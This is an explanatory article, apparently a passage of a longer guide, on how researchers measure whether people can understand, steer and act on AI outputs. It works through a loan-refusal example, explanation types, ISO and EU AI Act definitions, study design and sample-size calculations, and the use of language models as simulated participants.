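# Measuring whether people can understand, steer and act on AI outputs

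## What it means to understand, steer and act on an AI output

An AI system's output, such as a prediction, recommendation, text or image, helps people only if they can understand it, change it when it doesn't suit their purpose, and act sensibly on it. Researchers call these properties comprehensibility, controllability and actionability, and measure them with experiments and questionnaires. Much of this work comes from explainable AI, the field that develops ways to show people why a system produced its output.

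Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of $10,000. She earns $3,200 a month and spends 45 per cent of that on existing debts, including $480 a month for a car. Last year she made two late payments. The bank's model estimates a 27 per cent chance that she will default, meaning fail to repay, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 20 per cent. A loan officer looks at the estimate, agrees with it and sends her a refusal. Do the applicant and the officer understand this refusal? Can either change it? Does either know what to do next?

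Comprehensibility is how well people understand an output, its explanation or the system behind it. Controllability is how much people can change what the system produces or does. For generative models, which write text or make pictures, researchers also use the term steerability for how close a person can bring the output to their goal. Actionability is how well people can use an output to identify and take an action that serves their aim.

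A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant because it lends to nobody who has lived in the country for less than two years. She would fully understand the refusal but could do nothing except wait. If the loan officer has a slider that moves the estimate up or down by ten points, he has considerable control over the number, but he may not know how the model arrived at it or whether his adjustments make it more accurate. The applicant could also follow the instruction "pay off your car loan and apply again" without knowing why the car loan matters to the bank.

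Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) would dispute that last example. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, they argue that a recommendation without reasons for the decision gives people no actionable information, and their seven-question tool counts understanding the reasons as part of actionability. They have a point, because an applicant who doesn't know why the car loan matters can't work out whether a pay rise would do just as well. But the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, a health-education checklist they drew on, has separate sets of items for understandability and actionability, which seems better for research. With a single combined score, a researcher can't tell people who understood but couldn't act from people who acted sensibly without understanding.

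### What people understand, and how anyone would know

The applicant may understand the output itself, knowing that 27 per cent means the model predicts that about 27 in every 100 applicants like her will default, not that she fell 27 per cent short of the bank's requirements. She may understand an explanation that comes with the figure, such as a sentence attributing it mainly to her debt payments, and see that it describes the model's calculation and not her character. Or she may understand the system well enough to predict what it would do with an applicant who earned twice as much. Researchers call this ability to predict a system's output simulatability.

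A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Someone who correctly reads the sentence about debt payments has learned nothing about how the model treats income. A loan officer who has watched the model for years may predict its estimates well but misread every explanation on his screen. So the finding that "the explanation improved understanding" is incomplete until the researcher specifies what people understood.

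It is also incomplete until the researcher specifies whether it refers to perceived understanding, control or actionability, which people report about themselves, or the demonstrated kind, which they show in a task. The two can differ. The officer may tick "I understand how the model works" and then mispredict its estimate for four of the next five applicants. The applicant may rate the bank's letter as very helpful but have no answer when an interviewer asks what she will do about it.

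Singh and colleagues describe the ratings they collected as perceived actionability, because their participants read about hypothetical loan applicants and employees and could not take real steps to change a decision. Even collecting these ratings was an advance on common practice. They criticise many papers for calling a method "actionable" because it satisfies a technical definition, and then relying on the researchers' own intuition about what a person could act on.

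Perceptions matter in their own right, since an applicant who believes that nothing will help is unlikely to try anything. But they can't replace measures of performance. Researchers are strongly tempted to substitute them when studying actionability, because performance takes so long to observe. A researcher can ask somebody to predict the model's next estimate and have the answer within a minute, but watching an applicant choose a step, carry it out and apply again might take a year.

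### The loan officer and the applicant

The two people in the loan case have very different roles, and terms from *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) help distinguish them. The paper draws its vocabulary from interviews with nine doctors, who imagined choosing drug doses with an AI system's advice, and five teachers, who imagined placing students in computer science courses. The user deals with the system directly and makes the decision, while the stakeholders are all the people the decision affects. If the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor prescribes 50 mg, the recommendation is the output, the prescription is the decision, and what then happens to the patient is the outcome.

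In the loan case, the estimate of 27 per cent is the output, the refusal is the decision, and the outcome might be that the applicant borrows elsewhere at a worse rate. The officer is the user, and the applicant never uses the system.

Each property means something different for the officer and the applicant. The officer can override the estimate, ask for more documents or offer a smaller loan. The applicant can't alter the model or its threshold, but she can change facts about herself, correct a mistake in her file, complain, or go to another bank. Researchers use the word "recourse" for a person's ability to change an unfavourable automated decision by her own actions, which is roughly the kind of control available to people who don't operate the system. An explanation that suits the officer, such as how reliable the estimate is for people with short credit histories, may be useless to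 the applicant, and a test with one group is weak evidence about the other.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an action. Singh and colleagues propose a narrow definition, in which an explanation is actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. This works well for the refused applicant but poorly for the officer, who may want to check the decision, defend it or pass it to a colleague. It also leaves out the applicant who reasonably decides to try another bank. Mansi and colleagues take a much broader view. They catalogued 60 actions that the doctors and teachers they studied wanted to take, and linked them to 12 categories of information. The actions fall into three groups: interactions with the system, such as opening a record or asking for more information; actions outside it, such as telephoning a pharmacist; and changes in a person's own beliefs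 or choices.

Changes in belief make it hard to define what counts as acting on an output. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the variables in a model, said they would trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." An earlier literature survey, *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023), acknowledges that researchers don't traditionally count mental changes under actionability. It includes them because a change of mind, such as a decision to stop using a system, shapes what a person does afterwards. That is true, but if believing something new is an action, then almost any explanation that somebody reads and absorbs is actionable, and actionability becomes hard to distinguish from comprehensibility and trust. For measurement, it is cleaner to record beliefs separately and count an action when the person chooses or takes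 a step.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information, shown with an output, about why or how the system produced it. Studies often use five kinds, which might look like this for the refused loan.

| Kind of explanation | Content | What the applicant might read |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each input contributed to the output | "The average applicant's risk is 14 per cent. Your debt payments added nine points and your late payments added four." |
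| Counterfactual | Which changes to the input would have changed the output | "If your debt payments had been 30 per cent of your income, we would have approved the loan." |
| Prototype | A typical similar case | "A typical applicant whom we refuse spends 48 per cent of income on debt and has made two late payments." |
| Directive | Specific actions for reaching a different decision | "Pay off the $4,000 left on your car loan, then apply again." |
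| Input–output curve | How the prediction changes as one input changes | "With all else equal, your risk is 18 per cent if debt takes a quarter of your income, 20 per cent at 30 per cent and 27 per cent at 45 per cent." |

All five describe the same model and the same person, but they help her do different things. The feature importance shows her where the 27 per cent came from (14 plus nine plus four), but not how far her debts would have to fall. She can read that off the curve, which covers only this one input and assumes everything else about her stays the same. The prototype gives her someone to compare herself with, but she has to work out which similarities and differences matter.

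The counterfactual gives her a target. Software usually finds one by searching for a minimal change to the inputs that flips the decision. Singh and colleagues recount that researchers disagree about what the search should aim for. Some want the altered applicant to stay as close as possible to the real one. Others want to change as few inputs as possible, which may mean one large change instead of several small ones. Another approach is to offer several different counterfactuals, in the hope that at least one suits the reader. None of these criteria guarantees that a person can carry out the change. For example, "If you had been ten years older, we would have approved the loan" may be accurate, but the applicant can't act on it.

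Directive explanations fill that gap by naming a step. In the example, clearing the car loan frees $480 a month, which cuts the applicant's debt payments from 45 to 30 per cent of her income. But she may be unable to follow this instruction, even though it is the clearest in the table, because someone who needs to borrow $10,000 may well not have $4,000 to spare.

Information outside these five kinds can be useful too. Mansi and Riedl sort what explanations can contain into ten categories, and several concern the system's background and have little to do with the individual decision. One of their loan examples is a note that the model learned from 10,000 applications to banks in the southeastern United States and may not represent other regions. An applicant in Oregon could use that note to argue that the bank should look at her case again, even though it wouldn't help her improve her finances.

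### Definitions in standards and in EU law

Parts of this have formal definitions, which companies and regulators will test against. ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality model for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023), defines user controllability as how far a user can step in appropriately and in time while the system is working. The related term intervenability covers an operator who steps in to prevent harm or hazard. In the bank, the loan officer's override would come under user controllability, and an engineer shutting down a model that has begun to produce dangerous errors would come under intervenability.

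The definition concerns intervention and its timing. A user could intervene promptly and as often as he liked without ever getting the output he wanted, so a system can score well and still be hard to steer. The standard's nearest term for understanding is transparency, the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders. A bank could do well on transparency by sending every applicant forty accurate pages that none of them understood, so a study of comprehensibility has to test whether people understand what they are given.

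The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, went to a vote that closed on 12 March 2026, and as of June ISO/IEC still listed the new edition as under development. The draft keeps the definition of user controllability word for word, but its commentary now uses the term "controller" for whoever intervenes, meaning an authorised human or other external agent. The loan officer fits that description, but the applicant presumably doesn't.

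The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for the same two people. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers (the organisations that use them, here the bank) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it. These rules can apply to lending because the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection, as the European leasing federation Leaseurope notes.

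Article 86, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if it based a decision on such a system's output, and if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The legislators meant it to support a challenge. According to the accompanying recital, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) insists that it must enable them to contest decisions effectively. Nothing in the article obliges the bank to tell the applicant how to get a different answer next time, so a letter could enable her to contest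 the decision without giving her any useful guidance on recourse.

Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14 because the technical standards and national authorities were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

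Article 86 is harder to date. The amendment did not postpone its chapter, so on its face it has applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the rules for classifying a system as high-risk among those that do not apply until December 2027. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page sets out in full, also limits how the Act applies to older systems. If a private bank puts a high-risk system into service before that December 2027 date, only the Act's outright prohibitions apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. On that wording, an applicant whom a bank refuses in December 2026 has at best a weak claim to an Article 86 explanation, although a court could read the dates differently.

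## Setting up a study: comparison, task, participants and sample size

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan officers would make better decisions if each risk estimate came with an explanation. The claim "Explanations help loan officers" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the people, the explanation, the alternative and the outcome: "Loan officers who see the estimate and its feature importances will more often judge correctly whether a past borrower repaid than officers who see only the estimate." The bank can test this on old loans, but only those it granted, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

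### Choosing the comparison

That claim compares two conditions, but a study can include four: the officer alone, the system alone, the officer with the estimate, and the officer with the estimate and an explanation. Comparing the officer alone with the officer who gets the estimate shows what the output adds, but not whether an explanation would help. To measure the explanation's effect, the researcher has to give both groups the same estimate and only one group the explanation. A researcher who instead compares unaided officers with officers who get both will attribute the estimate's effect to the explanation.

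Testing the system alone takes little extra work, because the researcher only has to score its outputs against what happened. If she leaves this condition out, she may report that explanations raised officers' accuracy from 70 to 74 per cent without noticing that the model alone was right 78 per cent of the time. Officers with explanations would then be less accurate than the model, though the bank may have other good reasons to keep them. This condition makes no sense for refused applicants, since only they can act on the letter. The natural comparison for them is a letter that gives the decision without an explanation.

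Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if the explanation misdescribes the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends automatically testing whether explanations reflect the model before showing them to people, because otherwise a study may measure only a placebo effect. Researchers can also test for this effect directly by adding a group that reads a text of the same length and tone but with no information about the case. Studies of people's control over outputs also need a condition in which participants can adjust the output, as in experiments that let forecasters alter an algorithm's prediction.

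### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

The next choice is how closely the study should resemble real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguished three levels of evaluation, and researchers still use its terms.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, loan officers assess loan applications. This gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on the task it is built for. It is also slow and expensive, since professionals are scarce and charge for their time. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.

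Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output, or say which change to the input would alter it. Researchers can recruit more people for less money and isolate one factor, such as time pressure. Participants in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) checked and corrected a chat system's solutions to school-level maths problems. The solutions came with either standard reasoning or reasoning written for users, and the researchers recorded participants' opinions and performance. It remains uncertain whether such results carry over to a real job.

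Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations with a formula and involves no people. The formula might, for example, give higher scores to explanations that mention fewer inputs. This suits immature methods and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical, but the score means little unless someone has already shown that it corresponds to what people can use. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's age would score very well but be useless to her because she can't change her age.

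Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a study's claims should match its evaluation. A researcher who has shown only that her explanations are shorter can claim that, but not that they help loan officers make better decisions.

### The nutrition experiments

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested what researchers lose by using two popular shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. One is to ask people to predict the system's decision, which the paper calls a proxy task. The other is to rely on ratings of trust and preference.

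Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate, and got a quarter of the plates wrong. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the questions. One showed four photographs of plates that the system classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

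In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the system would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the system's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| Result | Predicting the system | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the example photographs | 62% | 37% |
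| Trusted the system with photographs more | 58% | 35% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either explanation | No significant difference between explanations |
| Accuracy when the system erred | 40% with photographs, 41% with ingredients | 63% with photographs, 48% with ingredients |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. In the decision task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the system's errors with the photographs. A designer who relied on either the prediction scores or the decision-makers' ratings would have missed this advantage.

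People alone were right 46 per cent of the time, people with a recommendation 68 per cent, and people with a recommendation and explanation 74 per cent. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent, so the explanations seemed to help, but the assisted people did no better than the system. The unaided participants did worse than a coin toss, which suggests they had little knowledge of their own to contribute. Dietitians might have scored differently.

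Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, and ten found them easier to understand. These results resemble those of the prediction experiment more than those of the decision experiment. The researchers suspect that talking through each choice made people attend to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The sample was small and came from a different population, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. Thinking aloud is useful for learning why people misread a screen, but it is a risky way to study how they normally behave.

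The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but they used only one task and a simulated system. The two experiments also differed in more than the question participants answered. Only the people predicting the system knew the true fat content, and they earned $2 for about seven minutes, while the others earned $5 for about ten. The study puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to draw conclusions about decisions from predictions or ratings, though it doesn't prove that every prediction test misleads.

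### Who takes part

Lay people are sometimes the right participants. They are the intended users of a meal app, and they can stand in reasonably well for loan applicants. They are poor substitutes for loan officers, who have seen thousands of files and have their jobs at stake. Yet when Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of when people rightly follow AI advice, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, they found that 20 used novices and seven used a simulated system.

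A sensible compromise is to run a large experiment with lay people and then a smaller one with professionals, using the same materials. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), on predictive policing, added a study of lay users partly to examine the role of expertise. Researchers also need to describe whom they recruited. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends measuring participants' knowledge of the domain, of AI and of data analysis objectively, and reporting it. Most studies instead ask participants to rate their own knowledge.

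### Who sees what

In a between-subjects design each person sees one condition, and in a within-subjects design each person sees several. A within-subjects design needs far fewer people because each person is compared with themselves, which largely cancels out differences in ability. Its weakness is that what people learn in one condition can carry over to the next. For example, a loan officer who has learned from explanations that the model penalises late payments will still know this in a later condition without them.

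Buçinca and colleagues sensibly used both designs, comparing help with no help between subjects and the two kinds of explanation within subjects. They also varied which kind came first. Varying the order balances out practice and fatigue, but people still remember what they have already seen, so a study of whether any explanation helps is usually safer between subjects.

### Pay, attention checks and preregistration

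Crowd workers lose nothing if they approve a bad loan in a simulated task, so researchers often pay them bonuses for correct answers. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. Researchers paid bonuses in 52 of them, usually without giving a reason for the amount, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few studies that varied the stakes had mixed results. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the system, and another found no effect on their trust in it.

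How a bonus is awarded matters more than whether there is one. One study in the review paid $5 extra to anyone who got more than 65 per cent of answers right. In the nutrition experiment, that rule would have rewarded people for accepting every recommendation unread. Paying for each correct answer gives people a reason to catch errors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on people's dependence on AI assistants, paid everyone regardless of performance, which is simpler and arguably fairer but relies on participants' goodwill to make an effort.

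Attention checks remove people who click without reading. Buçinca and colleagues asked "What color is the sky?" and dropped 17 of 200 people in one experiment and 11 of 113 in the other. In the policing study, the number of lay participants fell from 209 to 180. A researcher who needs 390 people and expects to lose 14 per cent should therefore recruit about 455. Exclusions can also bias the result. If long explanations bore people into failing the check, the explanation group will contain unusually patient readers, so the researcher should report exclusions separately for each condition.

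To preregister a study, the researcher files a dated plan before collecting data. The plan states the hypothesis, main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis. Explanation studies typically measure accuracy, trust, understanding, effort and preference. With five outcomes and two or three ways to exclude participants, at least one result will often look statistically significant by chance. The plan lets readers see which outcome the study was designed to test.

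### How many people

Suppose that 50 per cent of officers judge a difficult case correctly with the estimate alone, and the bank would care about a rise to 60 per cent. Each officer judges one case. The researcher accepts a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of people per group is roughly

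n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384.

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 388, so about 390 people per group, or 780 in all, is a safe plan. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small effects need much larger samples. Detecting a rise to 70 per cent takes about 90 people per group, while a rise to 55 per cent takes more than 1,500.

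The smallest difference worth finding should therefore depend on the decision at stake. Many researchers instead use a conventional "medium" effect. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a conversational guide to explanations, did this and calculated that it needed about 53 people in each of six conditions. The policing study used the same value, the default in its software. For two groups and a yes/no outcome, a medium effect is a rise from 50 to about 74 per cent, which is a large effect to expect from an explanation. *Designing Against Deskilling* started from the smallest effect its researchers cared about, which was a little over half the size of a medium effect, and needed 695 people across five conditions.

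Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people a study needs, but by less than it seems. Two answers from the same officer are more alike than answers from two different officers, so the second adds less information. Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people and 1 if they are identical. If each person gives m answers, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers as it would if each came from a different person.

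| Answers per person | People per group if ρ = 0.1 | People per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 109 | 172 |
| 10 | 74 | 144 |
| 24 | 54 | 128 |

A researcher who ignored the correlation between answers from the same person (ρ) would recruit 39 people, ask each of them ten questions and count 390 independent answers. If ρ is 0.1, those answers carry only as much information as 205 independent ones, and her chance of detecting the improvement falls from 80 per cent to about 53. If she also analyses the answers as independent, her risk of a false positive rises from 5 per cent to about 16.

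The nutrition study seems to have this problem in its comparison between people who saw explanations and people who saw only recommendations. Its reported statistics suggest that the researchers counted 2,016 answers from 84 people as separate observations. The difference (74 against 68 per cent) had a p-value of 0.02, but even a ρ of 0.05 would push that above 0.1, so the evidence that explanations improved overall accuracy is weak. The comparison between photographs and ingredient lists is sounder because the researchers made it within the same 65 people.

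Answers about the same case tend to be similar, as do answers from the same person. If every officer judges the same ten applications, one unusual application can distort the results. *Explanation Navigator* accounted for both kinds of similarity by fitting a model in which each participant and each question had its own baseline. For a complicated design, the most reliable way to choose a sample size is to simulate many datasets with plausible values, run the planned analysis on each and count how often it finds the effect.

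### What published studies leave out

Most papers that propose explanation methods contain no experiment with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Of these, 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 (0.7 per cent of the total) had conducted one.

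The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but left out "user study", the field's usual term for this work. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 eligible user studies in healthcare alone. An earlier review that Suh and colleagues cite put the share at one in five among 300 papers from leading AI conferences. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7 per cent. The exact share is unknown, but by any of these estimates, most papers don't report testing with people.

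Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues examined, 13 didn't report how many people took part. In some, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously defective alternative. In healthcare, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found an average of 34.5 participants per study. Twenty-one purely quantitative studies had 16 people or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the small sample as a limitation. Most researchers wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused an earlier one, which makes results hard to compare.

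*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, which averaged 95 participants each. Only 34 studies reported what participants knew about AI, and 61 didn't report their ages. Small samples can be fine for interviews that look for design problems, but they can't show that two explanations work equally well, because a study of 16 people would miss all but very large differences.

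### Language models as participants

Recruiting 780 people is expensive, so some researchers now use language models as participants instead. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, gave seven models the tasks from an earlier comparison of counterfactual and causal explanations, and reproduced most of its conclusions. Others, including *ConSim* (2025), use models as participants in prediction tests, but *ConSim* says they don't replace studies with people.

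Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran the broadest test for explanations, putting 14 models through adaptations of five human studies to see whether they ranked the explanations as people had. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88. These figures are less impressive than they sound because three of the studies compared only three conditions, which have six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with the human ranking. Two recent Claude models got a negative score on the study about improving a model. In a task of classifying short biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations could do little to improve their performance.

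Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, identify false positives as a more serious danger. In a replication of 156 experiments that they discuss, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. This makes them a poor way to test explanations, which often make no difference.

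Randomisation can also fail in simulated experiments. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a model playing a person fills in unstated details about that person to suit the conversation. A model told to play a 30-year-old man may play a keen athlete when a health coach uses technical language and a less active man when the coach speaks plainly. The two groups then contain different people, so a difference in satisfaction may have nothing to do with how the coach spoke. The researchers check for this by asking about facts that the treatment couldn't change, such as the character's race, and seeing whether the answers differ between conditions. Specifying more of the character in advance helps if the added details are relevant to the treatment and outcome, but can make the problem worse if they aren't.

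Some researchers reject the practice outright. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which simulated twelve real studies of where people first click on a page, calls synthetic participants "particularly untenable" and found that giving the models personas made only a superficial difference. Rejecting them outright seems too sweeping for pilot work. Models can cheaply expose confusing instructions or help cut twenty candidate explanations to three, as long as researchers then test those three with people. Even for this, researchers should first have the models repeat a similar human study that is too recent to be in their training data, preferably one that includes a comparison where people showed no effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) did a version of this with ratings of news headlines, and found that some models led to the same conclusions as people while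 others distorted the size of the effects.

For a final result, the defensible method is to combine simulated answers with real ones. Suppose 58 per cent of a human sample answer correctly, while the model predicts 66 per cent for those same people and 70 per cent for a much larger simulated sample from the same population. The simplest correction adds the 4-point difference between the model's predictions to the human result, giving 62 per cent. The model's general overestimation cancels out because it affects both predictions. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: researchers may use model estimates only after calibrating them on human data and showing that the two agree within a margin set in advance.

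So far, simulated decisions have only slightly reduced the number of human participants a study needs. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was as informative as having at most 11,275 human decisions. With a gain of that size, the loan example would need about 345 people per group instead of 390.

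## Testing understanding by asking people to predict the system

A loan officer who understands the bank's model should be able to roughly predict its decision on the next application. Researchers test this by hiding the model's output, asking people to predict it and counting how often they are right. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to mark. But small details of the set-up can create or hide an effect, and someone who predicts a model well may still use it badly.

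### Two tests and one score

In a forward simulation test, the officer studies past applications and the model's decisions on them. The researcher then puts these away, shows him new applications and asks whether the model would approve or refuse each one.

In a counterfactual simulation test, the officer sees one application with the model's decision and predicts what the model would do if a detail changed. For the refused applicant, he might be asked whether the model would still refuse her if her debt payments fell from 45 to 35 per cent of her income. It would, because her estimated risk doesn't fall to the bank's limit until those payments reach 30 per cent. Forward simulation draws on what the officer has learned about the model in general, while counterfactual simulation tests whether he knows what mattered in a particular case.

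The score is people's accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them. If officers predict 60 per cent of decisions correctly without explanations and 68 per cent with them, the score is 8 percentage points. The accuracy without explanations is subtracted because people learn a lot from examples alone. An officer who has seen sixteen applications and their decisions may notice, without an explanation, that applicants with late payments tend to be refused.

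The easiest way to spoil the test is to show people an explanation of the output they have to predict. Suppose the refused applicant's file came with its feature importances. The officer could add 14, nine and four, get 27 per cent and answer "refused" without understanding anything about the model. In forward simulation, explanations should therefore appear only with the study examples. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation of the original decision can stay on the screen, unless it mentions the same change as the question. For example, an officer who has read that the bank would have approved the loan with debt payments at 30 per cent shouldn't be asked what the outcome would be at 30 per cent.

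People can also score well by ignoring the model. If it is right nine times out of ten, a loan officer who is good at judging borrowers can predict its decisions by predicting who will repay. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test cases on which the model is wrong as often as it is right. In counterfactual tests, they can choose input changes that alter the output half the time, so that someone who always answers "same as before" scores only 50 per cent.

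### Whether a gain is more than chance

Suppose the officers got 60 per cent of 200 predictions right before they saw explanations and 68 per cent of 200 right afterwards. If all 400 answers are independent, the standard error of the 8-point gain (roughly, how much it would vary by chance if the researcher repeated the study) is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the gain could be chance. Detecting a true gain of this size with 80 per cent power would take about 560 independent answers in each round.

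If the officers answered the same 200 questions twice, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty better by counting the answers that changed. Suppose 26 went from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong. The gain is still 8 points, but its standard error is only 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 56 answers improved and 40 got worse, the gain is again 8 points, but the standard error is 4.9. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the two percentages. In both cases, the real uncertainty is probably larger, because answers from the same officer tend to be alike.

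### Five kinds of explanation, two clear gains

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine these precautions, and later researchers have borrowed much of their design. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks trained to identify either positive sentences in film reviews or, from personal records, people who earned more than $50,000 a year.

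In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered inputs twice, the second time with explanations of the original outputs. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods and collected 2,166 responses. The table shows the gains in percentage points. Its "reviews" and "income" columns combine both tests, and its last two columns combine both kinds of data.

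| Method | What people see | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The most influential features near this case, with weights | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output very probably stays the same | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar typical case, with important features | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that ends by changing the output | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
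| Composite | All four together | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The only statistically significant gains came from LIME on income records (interval 2 to 20 points) and the prototypes in counterfactual tests (1 to 18 points). Giving people all the explanations at once produced no clear improvement.

Even the two successes are uncertain. The table contains 20 comparisons, so about one would pass the usual threshold by chance if none of the methods worked. The p-values, 0.014 and 0.032, wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but the students also had a second try at the same questions and, in the forward test, a second look at the examples. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much this practice alone helped. But the intervals are so wide that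 some methods that appeared to fail may help.

The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". In the counterfactual test, these ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, and the range for income records was almost the same. A modest relationship is still possible, but a designer who chooses explanations by their ratings has little reason to expect better predictions.

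The individual questions suggest why some explanations failed. In one, the model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's explanation was the single-word rule "bittersweet", which didn't help people predict the result for a sentence without that word. LIME gave tiny weights to all the words that had changed, so people couldn't tell from the weights that changing them would reverse the result. After seeing explanations, people got this question right 7 times out of 13.

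### Letting people question the model

Sixteen examples aren't many, and some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people much more to work with. Their 173 participants, recruited online, tried to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. People are only about 60 per cent accurate at spotting fake reviews, against nearly 90 for the models, so participants couldn't predict the model well just by judging the reviews themselves.

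After each guess, participants saw the model's answer and could edit the review to try to change it, with the model's confidence updating as they typed. They averaged 7.5 edits per review, so over 30 reviews they saw the model's response to about 225 different texts. During training, some groups also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's answer. After every two training reviews, participants got a test review without highlights, so they didn't have to remember what they had learned for long.

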